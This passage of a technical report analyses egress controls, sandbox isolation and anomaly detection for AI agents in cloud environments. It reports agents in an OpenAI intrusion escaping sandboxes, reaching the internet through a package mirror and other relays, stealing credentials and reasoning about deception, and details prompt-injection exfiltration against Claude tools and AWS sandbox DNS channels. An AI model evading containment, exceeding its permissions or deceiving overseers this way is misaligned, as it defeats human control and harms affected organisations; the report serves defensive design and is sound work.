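An identity rule doesn't help in the third row, because the company's organization-wide policies apply only to its own users and roles. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they stored files in a stranger's account at Organization 1, which was not AWS. The network rule applies to the private (VPC) endpoint described earlier. AWS's sample policy allows a request only if both the caller and the bucket belong to the company.

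The network rule covers only requests that go through the private endpoint. If a server also has an ordinary route to the internet, the agent can reach S3 that way, so the firewall has to block the other routes. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* stresses that these rules are coarse and don't replace narrow permissions. Inside the perimeter, an agent can still copy the customer table to any company bucket its role can write to.

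Most companies will need exceptions. AWS's machine-learning service fetches ready-made models from buckets that AWS owns, and a business partner may need to receive files in its own bucket. AWS recommends naming the partner's account as well as its bucket in the rule, because if the partner deletes the bucket, someone else could create one with the same name and receive the files.

According to AWS (2025), the endpoint's optional log includes requests that the endpoint's policy denied. A reviewer can therefore see an agent's failed attempts to write to a stranger's bucket.

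### When the developer's own address is on the list

An agent often has to reach its model over the internet, so its allowlist may need to include the model developer's API address. All the developer's customers share that address, so it raises the same problem as S3's.

In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* examined the network settings for the tool in which Anthropic's Claude runs code. The default setting, "Package managers only", allowed connections to a short list of sites, and the first was Anthropic's own API, which also stores files. The post showed that instructions hidden in a document could make Claude upload the user's data to the attacker's Anthropic account, using the attacker's API key. The network filter allowed the upload because the API was on the list.

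Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope because it considered the issue a matter of model safety. Five days later, it said that the report was in scope and that it should not have closed it. Closing the report was also a mistake for a practical reason, because training can make a model less likely to obey hidden instructions, but a network rule can block the upload even when the model obeys them.

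The same weakness appeared in January 2026 in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product in which an agent works on a user's files. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, credits the security company Prompt Armor with finding it. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic then put a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that accepts only the session token issued to that machine, so an attacker's key no longer works there, even though the address is still on the list. Embrace The Red had suggested a similar fix in October, in which the sandbox would communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

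Anthropic has since written that it has put the most engineering effort into containment, which includes sandboxes and egress controls, and that many of its most surprising security failures have occurred there. The API address is a good example of why. Engineers presumably saw it as a safe destination because Anthropic ran it, but customers decide what their accounts there receive.

Other entries on such lists deserve the same suspicion. For example, the "Package managers only" setting also permitted GitHub, where anyone with an account can publish files. An operator who wants agents to download from GitHub but never upload to it needs a proxy that inspects traffic, or an internal copy of the code the agents use.

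### Chains of permitted services

Even if every entry on the allowlist looks harmless, the services behind those entries may pass data on to other destinations. Dehghantanha draws attacks on agents as a directed graph in which a defense blocks a link, and network traffic can be drawn the same way. Each workload, internal service and outside destination is a node. A link runs from *u* to *v* if *u* can get data of its choosing to *v*. Fetching a web page creates a link, because the sender chooses the text of the request.

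Let *Out*(*S*) be the set of nodes that can receive data from a sandbox *S* through any chain of links. The sandbox is isolated from the internet, *I*, only if

*I* ∉ *Out*(*S*)

Blocking the direct link *S* → *I* removes one chain and leaves all the others in place.

This test is deliberately cautious. It counts a chain even if a service in the middle keeps everything it receives and nothing reaches the internet, because an agent that takes over that service can make it forward any data. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the package server more than once, so it makes sense to count every chain for agents of that ability.

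#### A sandbox, a package mirror and the internet

OpenAI blocked its sandbox from connecting directly to the internet. But installing a new package required the sandbox to connect to a package server, or mirror, and the mirror to connect to the internet, so the sandbox could still reach the internet through the mirror.

On July 9, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly. According to OpenAI, the outbound network controls blocked the connection even though the agent controlled the machine, but the agent then reached the internet through the mirror.

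An operator could fix this in three ways:

| Fix | *Out*(*S*) afterwards | What agents lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the mirror | Empty | Every package not already installed in the sandbox |
| Preload the mirror and cut its internet link | {*M*} | Packages that nobody loaded in advance |
| Restrict what the mirror may fetch | {*M*, approved sites} | Packages from any other site |

Removing the mirror is the safest fix but also the most disruptive. It suits tests where the operator knows in advance what software will be needed and can install it all before the run.

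If the operator preloads the mirror, agents can still install common packages. A separate job outside the sandbox fills the mirror, which has no route to the internet, so an agent that takes over the mirror can't use it to contact anyone outside. The job must not automatically fetch packages that agents request by name, because that would restore a link to the internet, though a slower one. Instead, a person should choose what the job fetches, or the job should follow a fixed list. Agents can still leave notes for one another on a preloaded mirror unless the operator makes it read-only.

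Restricting the mirror's requests is the most convenient fix, but how well it works depends on where the restriction is placed. After the outage in early July, OpenAI restricted the requests that agents could make to the mirror, but agents were back on the internet within days. These restrictions were between the agents and the mirror, so an agent that found another flaw in the mirror could still reach the internet through it. A separate firewall between the mirror and the internet would have worked better, because an agent would have had to defeat it as well.

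Agents could still reach the approved sites through that firewall. On July 13, agents put a package in the account at Organization 1, had the mirror fetch it, and gained control of the mirror when it processed the package. Agents can use a site that stores packages for many customers to bring in hostile software as well as to send data out, so, as with S3, the operator has to approve particular accounts or packages rather than the whole site.

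#### Links that appear during a run

Checking the graph once isn't enough if agents can create resources, because each new resource can add nodes and links. For example, the web proxy that OpenAI's agents deployed on Hugging Face in May linked a site they could already reach to much of the internet. The public load balancers from July may have added links in the other direction, from the internet inward, and replies to outsiders can carry data out.

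The operator also has no control over links between outside services. OpenAI found that agents used the container they had taken over at Modal to forward requests through short-lived tunnels and return results through public text-sharing sites. Other agents combined a public web-testing service with a website that takes screenshots. There are too many services like these for an operator to list, so it has to block a link that starts on its own network and stop agents from creating new links.

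### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first measures, on July 20, were drastic. It blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers and initially denied all outbound network access to workloads in the research container service. It greatly reduced the service's connection to WebCache and deleted the private links between the two. It also blocked access to the package server and later removed the server from the environment, which is the first fix in the table above.

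OpenAI's longer-term plan of action accepts the argument about chains. It says that blocking direct access proved insufficient because shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links could provide "transitive paths" out. The plan makes these changes to network access:

- Research clusters may contact only a tightly controlled set of approved destinations, and OpenAI is limiting the indirect routes as well.
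- High-risk or untrusted workloads may have no internet access, direct or indirect. They may use only a cached internet service, and only where a specific workflow needs it.
- Other research workloads may use the cached service, including to fetch live pages, if OpenAI approves their case.
- Network gateways and independent firewalls enforce these limits, and further controls are meant to stop workloads or compromised services from changing their own network boundaries or creating new outbound paths.

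OpenAI is also adding alerts for unusual outbound traffic.

The changes to confined execution address agents that break out of their containers. High-risk code must now run in virtual-machine sandboxes, which separate it from the host more strongly than containers do. Two independent layers restrict network traffic, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. The second layer matters because agents did break out. On July 9, two gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, and on July 19, others used a recently published Linux flaw to take over the machine beneath the package server. An agent with that much control may be able to switch off a filter on the same machine, but the cluster's filter would still apply.

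OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still reach. This is probably the most important change, because the package server was a supporting service.

The plan addresses the right problem, but it lists some of the work as still under way and gives no test results. The cached internet service works like a preloaded mirror if high-risk workloads can read only pages stored beforehand. If it fetches pages on request, it is another relay, and agents escaped through WebCache in May despite OpenAI's central controls on it. OpenAI says it is developing tools that use its own models to test whether the boundaries hold, which should help to find such relays.

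### The dispute over AWS's agent sandbox

In 2025 and 2026, security researchers and Amazon disagreed about whether a sandbox that could look up external domain names was isolated. The sandbox was part of AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. AgentCore's Code Interpreter runs code written by an agent, and customers choose one of three network modes for it. Public mode has full internet access. AWS originally described sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". VPC mode connects the tool to a private network that the customer controls.

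BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that code in sandbox mode could look up any name on the internet. The security company's researchers used the lookups to send data out and receive commands. Their timeline is as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the problem, and AWS reproduces it three days later |
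| November 1 | AWS deploys a fix |
| November 17 | AWS says that it has withdrawn the fix and is working on a sturdier one |
| December 23 | AWS says that it will change the documentation instead |
| March 16, 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| April 15 | AWS blocks the channel |

Unit 42 found the same channel independently and reported it to AWS in November 2025.

Amazon replied publicly, in a statement BeyondTrust reprints, that its services were "operating as expected". It said that sandbox mode gives network access only to S3, that name lookups are on because S3 operations need them, and that customers who want complete isolation should use VPC mode, where they also control lookups. Amazon also said that the researcher's report had led it to clarify the documentation, which now specifies only "limited external network access".

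The need to reach S3 justified allowing some lookups, but not all of them. A program normally needs a lookup to find S3, but only of AWS's own names, and the change in April showed that AWS could permit those and refuse the rest. Customers who read the revised documentation would have known that lookups were possible, but those who chose sandbox mode before the revision had relied on a promise of complete isolation. AWS also rated the problem 7.5 out of 10 for severity, which is hard to reconcile with calling it expected behavior.

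To carry out the attacks the researchers demonstrated, an attacker first has to get code into the interpreter, for example through instructions hidden in a file. The attacker can then steal only what the interpreter's role can read, but BeyondTrust notes that a default role in AWS's starter kit could read every S3 bucket and every stored secret in the account.

Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested all three modes on April 26. Sandbox mode no longer looked up outside names, and it could connect to S3 but not to the other AWS services in the test. In VPC mode, Gebala's private network had no route to the internet and connections to outside sites failed, but the resolver still looked up outside names. Those lookups also failed when Gebala added a name filter that approved only Amazon's domain. Gebala didn't try to send data through the lookups. AWS's advice to move to VPC mode was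 therefore incomplete without the name filter, which AWS did recommend to Unit 42.

S3 also remained open after the April fix. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* showed that code in sandbox mode could still read from and write to other organizations' buckets. The code didn't even need a role of its own if the bucket's owner had made it public or supplied a link that granted access. Sonrai used this to send commands in and results out, but said it wasn't a vulnerability, because AWS had documented S3 access from the start. AWS can't know which buckets each customer needs, and a new restriction could break existing work. Sonrai recommends VPC mode with an endpoint policy that names the permitted buckets.

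The results for each configuration are:

| Configuration | Looks up outside names | Can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | The whole internet |
| Sandbox, since April 2026 | No | S3, including other organizations' buckets |
| VPC, without a name filter | Yes | Services for which the customer has set up a private endpoint |
| VPC, with a name filter | No | The same services |

In the last configuration, the customer still needs an endpoint policy if one of those services is S3. AWS offers an automatic check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, that marks both public and sandbox modes as non-compliant. Customers who adopt it are in effect choosing VPC mode for every interpreter they configure themselves.

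Both weaknesses fit the argument about chains. The sandbox had no direct link to the internet, but it could reach a resolver that forwarded queries and a storage service that stored files for anyone.

### What agents lose without the internet

Strict egress control makes agents less useful. A coding agent needs packages and up-to-date documentation, and a research agent may need the open web. OpenAI's package server and WebCache existed for this reason.

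Blocking access can also encourage the behavior that the operator wants to prevent. OpenAI found that its models probed and exploited their environment especially often when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken, as in the spreadsheet task of May 8. An operator who closes a route should therefore check that the remaining tasks are still possible, and tell the agent to stop and report when one isn't. This removes a reason for the agent to look for a way around the block, but the block is still needed because the agent may ignore the instruction.

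The direct cost can be small. Gebala's test cost eight cents, and AWS's basic name filter costs 60 cents per million lookups. But the test took six hours, and the first attempts in VPC mode failed because a firewall rule was missing. A private network also needs an endpoint for each AWS service that the agent uses. AWS notes that AgentCore's browser tool needs internet access, so a customer who wants that tool can't close the network completely.

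For most coding work, a preloaded package mirror and a stored copy of the documentation seem a reasonable compromise. Developers will sometimes have to wait for someone to approve a new package, but most projects use the same packages from day to day.

A research agent needs live web access because the whole web can't be preloaded, but the operator can limit what it could leak by dividing the work between two agents. The first searches the web without access to company data or cloud credentials, and saves what it finds. The second uses those findings to work on the company's data, but has no outbound network access. If the findings contain hidden instructions, the second agent may obey them, but it can't send the data anywhere. This fails if the second agent can pass messages back to the first, so files should move only from the first agent to the second. The split is also awkward for work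 that alternates between private data and the web, such as checking a customer's complaint against a supplier's website. The operator has to accept some risk in such cases, but an inspecting proxy that permits only the supplier's site and refuses uploads would keep it fairly small.

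## Detecting unusual activity in time to act

Permissions and network filters have to leave an agent enough freedom to do its job, so some unauthorized acts will get past both. Anomaly detection is meant to pick these acts out of a much larger number of legitimate ones early enough to stop them.

### Rules, baselines and comparison with the task

A fixed rule raises an alert whenever a particular event occurs, such as the creation of an administrator, a long-term key or a public endpoint. It needs no history, so it works from the first day, and it suits events that are rare and serious. IAMTrail's *GuardDuty Announcements*, a page that tracks notices from AWS's threat-detection service, reports that AWS added a library of such rules in September 2026. Customers can use a dry-run mode to measure how many alerts a rule would send before they turn it on. They can also switch rules on account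 by account, because an action such as deleting network flow logs can be routine in one account and a sign of compromise in another. A company that keeps its agents in a separate account can therefore apply much stricter rules there than in the accounts where its engineers work.

A fixed rule can also count events. Elastic, which sells log-search and security software, publishes a rule that raises an alert when a single AWS identity makes more than five different discovery calls within ten seconds through AWS's command-line program. Discovery calls list or describe what an account contains. An intruder exploring an unfamiliar account would trigger the rule, but so would a coding agent that a developer has asked to list the company's servers. Elastic's *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* lists administrators and automated systems as sources of false alarms.

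Fixed rules catch only the activity someone thought to write a rule for. A statistical baseline can catch some of the rest by comparing each identity's activity with its own past. Elastic's *Spike in AWS Error Messages* describes a machine-learning rule of this type that looks for an unusual rise in errors. An agent that keeps trying things its role doesn't permit would produce such a rise, whatever it was trying to do. But a baseline misses unauthorized acts that resemble the identity's usual work.

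The third method is to give a second model the agent's task, the operator's rules and the proposed action, and ask whether the action fits the task and rules. Only this method is designed to check that fit directly, which is what determines whether creating a resource or channel is unauthorized. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, an "auto-review" model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. OpenAI also ran this reviewer on records from the Hugging Face intrusion, and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless actions the reviewer flagged, so nobody outside the company can calculate its precision.

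An operator needs the prompt to check whether actions fit the task, so it can't check a thief's actions this way when only the thief has the prompt. A vague instruction such as "deploy the app" also makes it hard for the reviewing model to judge which actions fit. If that model reads the same web pages as the agent, hidden instructions could mislead them both.

The methods give different results on the same events:

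| Event | Fixed rule | Baseline for the identity | Comparison with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent told to test an internal tool puts it on the internet | Alert, if a rule covers that kind of endpoint | Alert, if the agent has never made one before | Alert |
| An agent that creates buckets every day makes one that today's task doesn't need | No alert | No alert | Alert, if the task is clear |
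| A new task requires the first database the agent has ever created | No alert | False alarm | No alert |
| A thief launches an expensive server with an agent's stolen key | Alert, if a rule covers that kind of server | Probably an alert | Alert only if the operator also looks for log entries that match no agent trace |

### Why an agent's history is a poor guide

Unusual activity can be harder to spot in an agent than in a payroll administrator, who does much the same work every month and would stand out by suddenly looking into network settings. An agent may deploy a website on Monday and reorganize a database on Tuesday. A single new assignment can involve all the changes that Elastic warns can cause false alarms from its error rule: changes to automation scripts, new services, different uses of existing services, and changes to permissions.

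Suppose a company has 200 agents, and once a week each gets a task that involves a service it hasn't used in the past month. A detector that alerts on first use will send about 29 alerts a day, even if no agent misbehaves. The company can loosen the baseline until the alerts stop, but after a month of varied work an agent will have created servers, buckets and keys, so one more of any of these will look normal.

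Giving each task its own identity makes audit logs much easier to read, but it leaves a baseline no history to use. Palo Alto Networks' *Cloud AI agent was modified* documents a cloud alert that has a 30-day training period and needs a 14-day activation period before it can start. An identity that lasts an hour would expire before then.

Operators can avoid this problem by grouping sessions by type of task instead of by identity. Nightly backups all look alike, so a backup session that created a user account would stand out, even if its identity was a minute old. Baselines help little with open-ended work, where no two tasks are alike. Fixed rules for the most dangerous events and comparing the agent's actions with its assigned task work better there.

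### How many alerts are real

A detector can be accurate on each event and still send mostly false alarms, because legitimate events are so much more common. Let *N* be the number of events, *u* the number that are unauthorized, *d* the share of unauthorized events that the detector catches, and *f* the share of legitimate events that it wrongly flags. Then

Precision = *du* / (*du* + *f*(*N* − *u*))

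Suppose a company's cloud accounts log 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are unauthorized. A detector that catches 90% of the unauthorized events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 0.9% of its alerts would be correct. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 168 hours a day, the work of 21 full-time analysts.

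If the company applies the same detector only to the 2,000 events that created something, and these include all ten unauthorized ones, the detector still raises the 9 correct alerts but wrongly flags only about 2 of the 1,990 legitimate events. About 9 of 11 alerts, or 82%, are then real, and one person can check them all in under two hours. The share of real alerts is higher because one in 200 of the events checked is unauthorized, instead of one in 100,000.

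The improvement depends on several assumptions:

- All ten unauthorized events are creations. If four of them were copies of customer data, the restricted detector would never examine those four and would catch five or six events instead of nine.
- The false-alarm rate stays at 0.1%. Creation events are more varied than routine reads, so the rate could well be higher. At 1%, there would be about 20 false alarms and precision would fall to 31%.
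- The detection rate also stays the same, although an extra bucket may be harder to recognize than a port sweep.
- Each event raises at most one alert.

Even at 31%, an analyst would have a manageable list, so it makes sense to start with creation events and add other events as time allows, while relying on egress controls for data that leaves through existing resources.

Another way to raise precision is to monitor something that no legitimate work involves, so that hardly any alerts can be false. A decoy credential, for example, looks like a real key but gives access to nothing valuable, and it triggers an alert when anyone tries it. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a group of decoy servers stocked with such keys. Over six days, machines rented from Google Cloud stole 53 of the keys and tried each one on Amazon's AI model service within ten seconds of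 stealing it.

A decoy catches only intruders who pick it up. The thieves in this case were running a script and not, as far as anyone knows, an AI agent. But the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion repeatedly looked for exposed credentials and used them, so decoys in OpenAI's research environment might well have revealed the agents early.

### Detectors built for agents

Google's Agent Platform Threat Detection covers agents that customers run on Google's Agent Runtime hosting service. It has two groups of detectors, all in preview, according to Google Cloud's documentation.

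The runtime detectors monitor the agent's container for malicious programs, attempts to break out, searches for passwords and keys, cryptocurrency mining, and reverse shells, which give an outside machine a command line. A language-processing model also checks scripts for malicious code. The mining detector recognizes a protocol that mining software commonly uses, so it might have detected ROME's mining.

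The control-plane detectors read audit logs and the agent's own output logs. Google assigns them these default severities:

| What the agent did | Severity |
|---|---|
| Scanned network ports | Low |
| Made an unauthorized call to an outside project | Low |
| Fetched a token for its service account from the metadata server | Low |
| Looked up its own permissions | Low if the request was authorized, high if not |
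| Tried to reach protected data in BigQuery across a network boundary | Low |
| Saved BigQuery data outside the organization | High |
| Exported a Cloud SQL database to a public or outside bucket | High |

With these settings, an operator who pages staff only for high-severity findings will usually learn of a problem only after data has left. The earlier signs are rated low because they are often harmless. Many agents, for example, fetch tokens as part of their normal work. But OpenAI's first alert in June was for a port sweep, which Google would also rate as low. An operator could page someone when one agent triggers several low-severity findings within an hour, since the combination is less likely to be harmless than any single finding.

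Google turns the control-plane detectors on by default, but the Cloud SQL ones read data-access logs that customers have to enable. If the runtime detectors find no incident, the service stores nothing about the events it examined, so investigators can't review them later. Most importantly, the detectors listed here look for signs of an attack, so an agent that uses its normal tools to create an internal server nobody asked for would not trigger any of them.

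The Palo Alto Networks alert covers a different risk, that a cloud identity modifies an AI agent, for example to remove a restriction. It uses AWS or Google Cloud audit logs. Its severity is "informational", or "low" if the modification is unusual. After an alert, the product holds back repeats for a deduplication period of five days, which is longer than the main part of the Hugging Face intrusion took. A company should use this alert in investigations that something else has started, because few analysts will read informational alerts as they arrive.

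### An agent's speed and a log's delay

Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* (November 2026) shows how quickly an attacker's agents can act. It uses CloudTrail records to reconstruct a 16-day intrusion involving eight AWS identities in four accounts. The attacker used CyberStrikeAI, a tool that automates break-ins with AI agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports its use in another campaign. The agents were doing what the attacker wanted rather than straying from a legitimate task.

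Elastic also published two detection rules it built to catch the intrusion, and indicators, such as network addresses, that other companies can search for in their own logs. Rules based on one attack should work well against the same tool used in the same way, but they are less certain to help with a company's own agents, which behave differently and have valid credentials.

Fifty-six calls in 141 milliseconds is one every 2.5 milliseconds, too fast for a model to have plausibly chosen them one at a time. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent needed 348 milliseconds to pick out one useful tool on a decoy server run by AWS. The 56 calls therefore probably came from a script, or from several workers acting at once. Such a burst shows that software made the calls, but software also makes the calls in every legitimate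 automated deployment.

The time before anyone can respond has three parts:

Delay = *L* + *R* + *H*

*L* is the time the log entry takes to arrive, *R* is the wait until the detection rule runs next, and *H* is the time a person needs to notice the alert, understand it and act. For AWS, *L* averages about five minutes. A rule that runs every five minutes adds between zero and five minutes, or 2.5 on average. If a person then takes 15 minutes, which is quick, the total averages about 22.5 minutes.

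| Case | Pace | Where a response after 22.5 minutes would fall |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic's burst | 56 calls in 0.141 seconds | Long after the burst, though a small fraction of the 16 days |
| The agent on AWS's decoy server | 94 actions in 12.7 minutes | Almost ten minutes after the last action |
| An AI-assisted break-in to an AWS account | Stolen credential to running code in eight minutes | More than 14 minutes after the code ran |
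| The Hugging Face intrusion | About 17,600 actions in two and a half days | After roughly 110 actions |

The third case comes from Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026). According to the security company Sysdig, the attackers used a stolen user's read-only access to explore many services. A rule on discovery calls could have warned the victim at that stage, but probably not soon enough for a person to prevent what came next. The attackers went on to launch a GPU server that would have cost the victim $23,600 a month. The internet-security company Akamai estimated the duration of the Hugging Face intrusion.

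A person reading log-based alerts therefore can't prevent an agent's first acts, and often can't prevent a short attack at all. But a late alert is still useful. A competent team has plenty of chances to stop an intrusion that lasts 16 days, and in the Hugging Face case a response after 110 actions would have prevented more than 99% of what followed.

Replacing the person with software removes *H* but leaves *L* and *R*. In May 2026 Elastic advertised containing incidents in under ten seconds, but these involved account phishing, not agents. If the log entry takes five minutes to arrive, the other steps hardly matter. The agent on the decoy server would have completed about 56 of its 94 actions in 7.5 minutes.

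To respond sooner, the operator needs a faster record than the audit log. The software around the agent receives each tool call before the cloud does, so a check there can block the call. Google's runtime detectors monitor the agent's container and report in near-real time, but the process that collects the information can take up to a minute to start.

Rules that search recent logs can also miss entries that arrive late. Elastic's discovery rule, for example, searches the previous six minutes. If a rule with that window selects entries by event time rather than arrival time, it will miss any that take longer than six minutes to arrive. An operator should test such a rule with a deliberately late entry.

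### Using language agents to investigate

A company with too many alerts may ask AI agents to investigate them, as Hugging Face did with some success. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Legion Security, tested how well agents do this.

The researchers built a simulator that generates the records of an invented company, including logins, emails, file operations, network traffic and cloud API calls. It adds harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as late-night sessions and logins by traveling employees. They then insert one of 74 attack scenarios written by a security expert. The agent receives a short alert with a starting clue, queries the records, and writes a report on what happened.

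In the main test, five agent designs used GPT-5.5, with at most 20 model calls per investigation. The designs ranged from an agent that could proceed as it liked to a coordinator with a team of specialists. All five investigated every scenario at a healthcare company with more than 300 employees and 600,000 events. They also investigated half of the scenarios at a company with more than two million events. The researchers ran each scenario five times at each company and averaged the results:

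| Measure | Range across designs and companies |
|---|---|
| Share of attack events that the agent came across | 89% to 97% |
| Share of expected conclusions in its report | 91% to 96% |
| Share of the attack's indicators (network addresses, domains, web links, email addresses) in its report | 82% to 88% |
| Share of the indicators in its report that really belonged to the attack | 61% to 72% |

The agents usually worked out what had happened, but they attributed too many harmless websites and email correspondents to the attack. If an attack has ten indicators, an agent with 85% recall and 67% precision will list eight or nine of them, plus about four harmless ones. An analyst can strike those out, but a program that automatically blocked everything on the list would cut them off too.

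Tripling the suspicious-looking harmless activity lowered one design's precision only from 69% to 67%, and tripling all activity lowered it to 65%. Precision varied more with the choice of model, ranging from 40% to 85% in a smaller comparison of other models. The agent with 85% precision reached only 37% of the expected conclusions. Agents did better than fixed investigation scripts.

The designs did worst on slow attacks and on thefts by employees using their own credentials. In a scenario where an employee who has resigned downloads files in bulk, they reached between 52% and 72% of the expected conclusions. Every download was permitted, so only the overall pattern was wrong. This result is the most relevant to cloud monitoring because unauthorized creation of resources or data channels by a company's own agent is the same kind of problem.

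The benchmark has limits for this purpose. Only nine scenarios belong to its cloud family, and the indicators don't include servers, keys or buckets, so an agent gets no credit on that measure for finding one. Every investigation starts from a real attack, so an agent never has to conclude that an alert was false. That would be its main job at a company with 1,000 false alarms a day. The comparison with human analysts is unfinished, so the results don't show whether they would do better than agents. The records are simulated, and newer models may score higher.

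### What OpenAI is changing

OpenAI's plan of action after the intrusion uses all three detection methods. OpenAI will give each research environment the same basic monitoring of IAM, network and control-plane activity. It is also installing more sensors on host machines to detect workload anomalies and attempts to gain higher privileges. It is adding decoy-based tripwires and automated programs that regularly test whether the controls work. These tests matter because agents stole credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors on July 19, and a lack of alerts may mean that a sensor has stopped working.

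OpenAI's largest change is to its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a system reads an agent's written reasoning and tool calls. OpenAI had focused this monitoring on its employees' use of coding agents. It has extended the monitoring to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors look for signs of behavior such as deception, data exfiltration and attempts to get around safeguards.

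OpenAI says that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly on a message board and wrote explicitly about deception in their reasoning. But OpenAI expanded the system after studying this intrusion, so detecting the same intrusion is an easy test. Outside testers also found gaps in the monitoring that OpenAI was using in late July. The method also depends on models continuing to write down their reasons.

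### Who may stop an agent

An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. On June 27, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the right evaluation but let the evaluation continue. OpenAI needed a rule for how to respond more than it needed a better detector.

OpenAI's new procedure aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after monitoring finds something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment themselves. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page, and on tools that stop every run of a given type at once.

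An alert that pages the team now stops the run by default, unless somebody can show that the alert is false. The June alert was real, so this rule would have required a pause if a port sweep counted as severe enough to page anyone. OpenAI is still writing the severity scale that will decide such cases. On July 19, a pause 30 minutes after the 12:03 alert would have come hours before agents created the two pods and the administrator account.

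The plan also includes a commitment to decide who may isolate systems, notify other companies and approve a restart. It makes sense to let any on-call responder stop a run but require someone more senior to approve restarting it. Wrongly stopping an evaluation usually wastes some computing time, and the researchers who want its results are badly placed to judge whether it should continue.

#### Which alerts should suspend credentials automatically

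Because people are too slow for the first few minutes, some alerts should suspend an agent's credentials without waiting for anyone. The choice depends on precision and on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the alert's precision, *B* the damage that an immediate suspension prevents compared with waiting for a person, and *C* the cost of suspending an agent wrongly. Automatic suspension is worthwhile on average if

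*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If *B* is $10,000 and *C* is $500, suspension is worth its cost when precision is above about 5%. The detector that covers a million events falls below that threshold. Its nine correct suspensions a day would prevent $90,000 of damage, but its 1,000 wrong ones would cost $500,000. If restricted to creation events, the same detector would prevent the same damage at a cost of about $1,000.

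The figures are invented, and *C* varies widely. Suspending an agent that is summarizing documents wastes a few minutes, but suspending one that is halfway through moving a hospital's appointment system to a new database could leave both the old and new copies unusable. Suspending a credential that 50 agents share stops all 50. The operator should therefore suspend a single session where possible, and decide in advance which tasks need a person's approval before any interruption. Anyone who can trigger the alert could also sabotage the company by stopping its agents.

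A reasonable policy would match the response to the alert:

| Alert | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| An agent uses a decoy credential | Suspend the session and pause the run |
| An agent creates an administrator or long-term key that is not on the approved list | Disable the new account or key, suspend the session and page someone |
| An agent creates a public endpoint without approval | Block outside traffic to the endpoint and page someone, but let the agent continue |
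| An agent makes a burst of discovery calls | Record it, and page someone if the agent then creates an identity |
| An agent departs from its baseline | Add the alert to the queue for review |

Suspending the agent's credential doesn't disable anything the agent has already created. Elastic's *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* advises responders to disable or replace the access key, restrict outbound connections from the machine that made the calls, and then search the full log for later changes. For an agent, that search should produce a list of everything the session created, and the responder should disable each item before letting the agent resume. Disabling is better than deleting at this stage because the responder can re-enable the resource if the alert was false, or examine it if the alert was real.

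## The conflict of interest when the model's developer runs the infrastructure

The company that developed an agent often employs the people who read the alerts and logs, decide what the agent did, and decide whom to tell. Sometimes it also owns the cloud that holds the records. Customers, victims and the public then depend on the company's judgment about an event that could embarrass it.

### A risk to judgment

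Under the standard definition, proposed by the philosopher Michael Davis in 1982, a person or company has a conflict of interest if someone relies on it to exercise judgment on their behalf and it has another interest that tends to interfere with that judgment. *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment* (Schwab, 2019) builds on Davis's work but departs from it. In the broadest terms, it defines conflicts by their threat to good judgment.

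The broader definition suits agents better. Davis's version clearly covers an AWS customer who relies on AWS to keep a complete log. It is a weaker fit for the stranger whose storage account OpenAI's agents used in July, because that person had never asked OpenAI to judge anything for them. But they still depended on OpenAI's investigators to notice and report the intrusion, and OpenAI had reasons to prefer that it get less attention.

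Neither definition requires wrongdoing. A judge whose sister is the plaintiff has a conflict from the start, but might well rule fairly. Courts want such judges to step aside because nobody else can tell whether the relationship affected the ruling. A conflict can also distort judgment without any dishonesty. An engineer who helped build an agent may find that its role gave it too many permissions, consider the matter explained, and never ask why the agent used the extra ones. Knowing about a conflict therefore helps outsiders decide how much to rely on a company's word, but doesn't show whether the company has hidden anything.

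### Four arrangements

The conflict is stronger or weaker depending on who holds which records and who has money at stake.

An integrated provider develops a model and also operates the infrastructure that runs it. Google, for example, sells its Gemini models and hosts customers' agents on Google Cloud, and Alibaba trained ROME on its own cloud. Amazon is in a similar position when its engineers use Kiro, its coding agent, on AWS. A company can have this conflict of interest without having trained the agent's model, because it also loses if customers stop trusting the agent it sells.

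Other developers rent their infrastructure. OpenAI's research environment, for example, included an account with a public cloud. The cloud provider holds the audit log but doesn't ordinarily search it for misbehaving agents, and publishing what it found would breach its customer's confidentiality. Unless a court or regulator demands the log, outsiders still learn only what the developer tells them.

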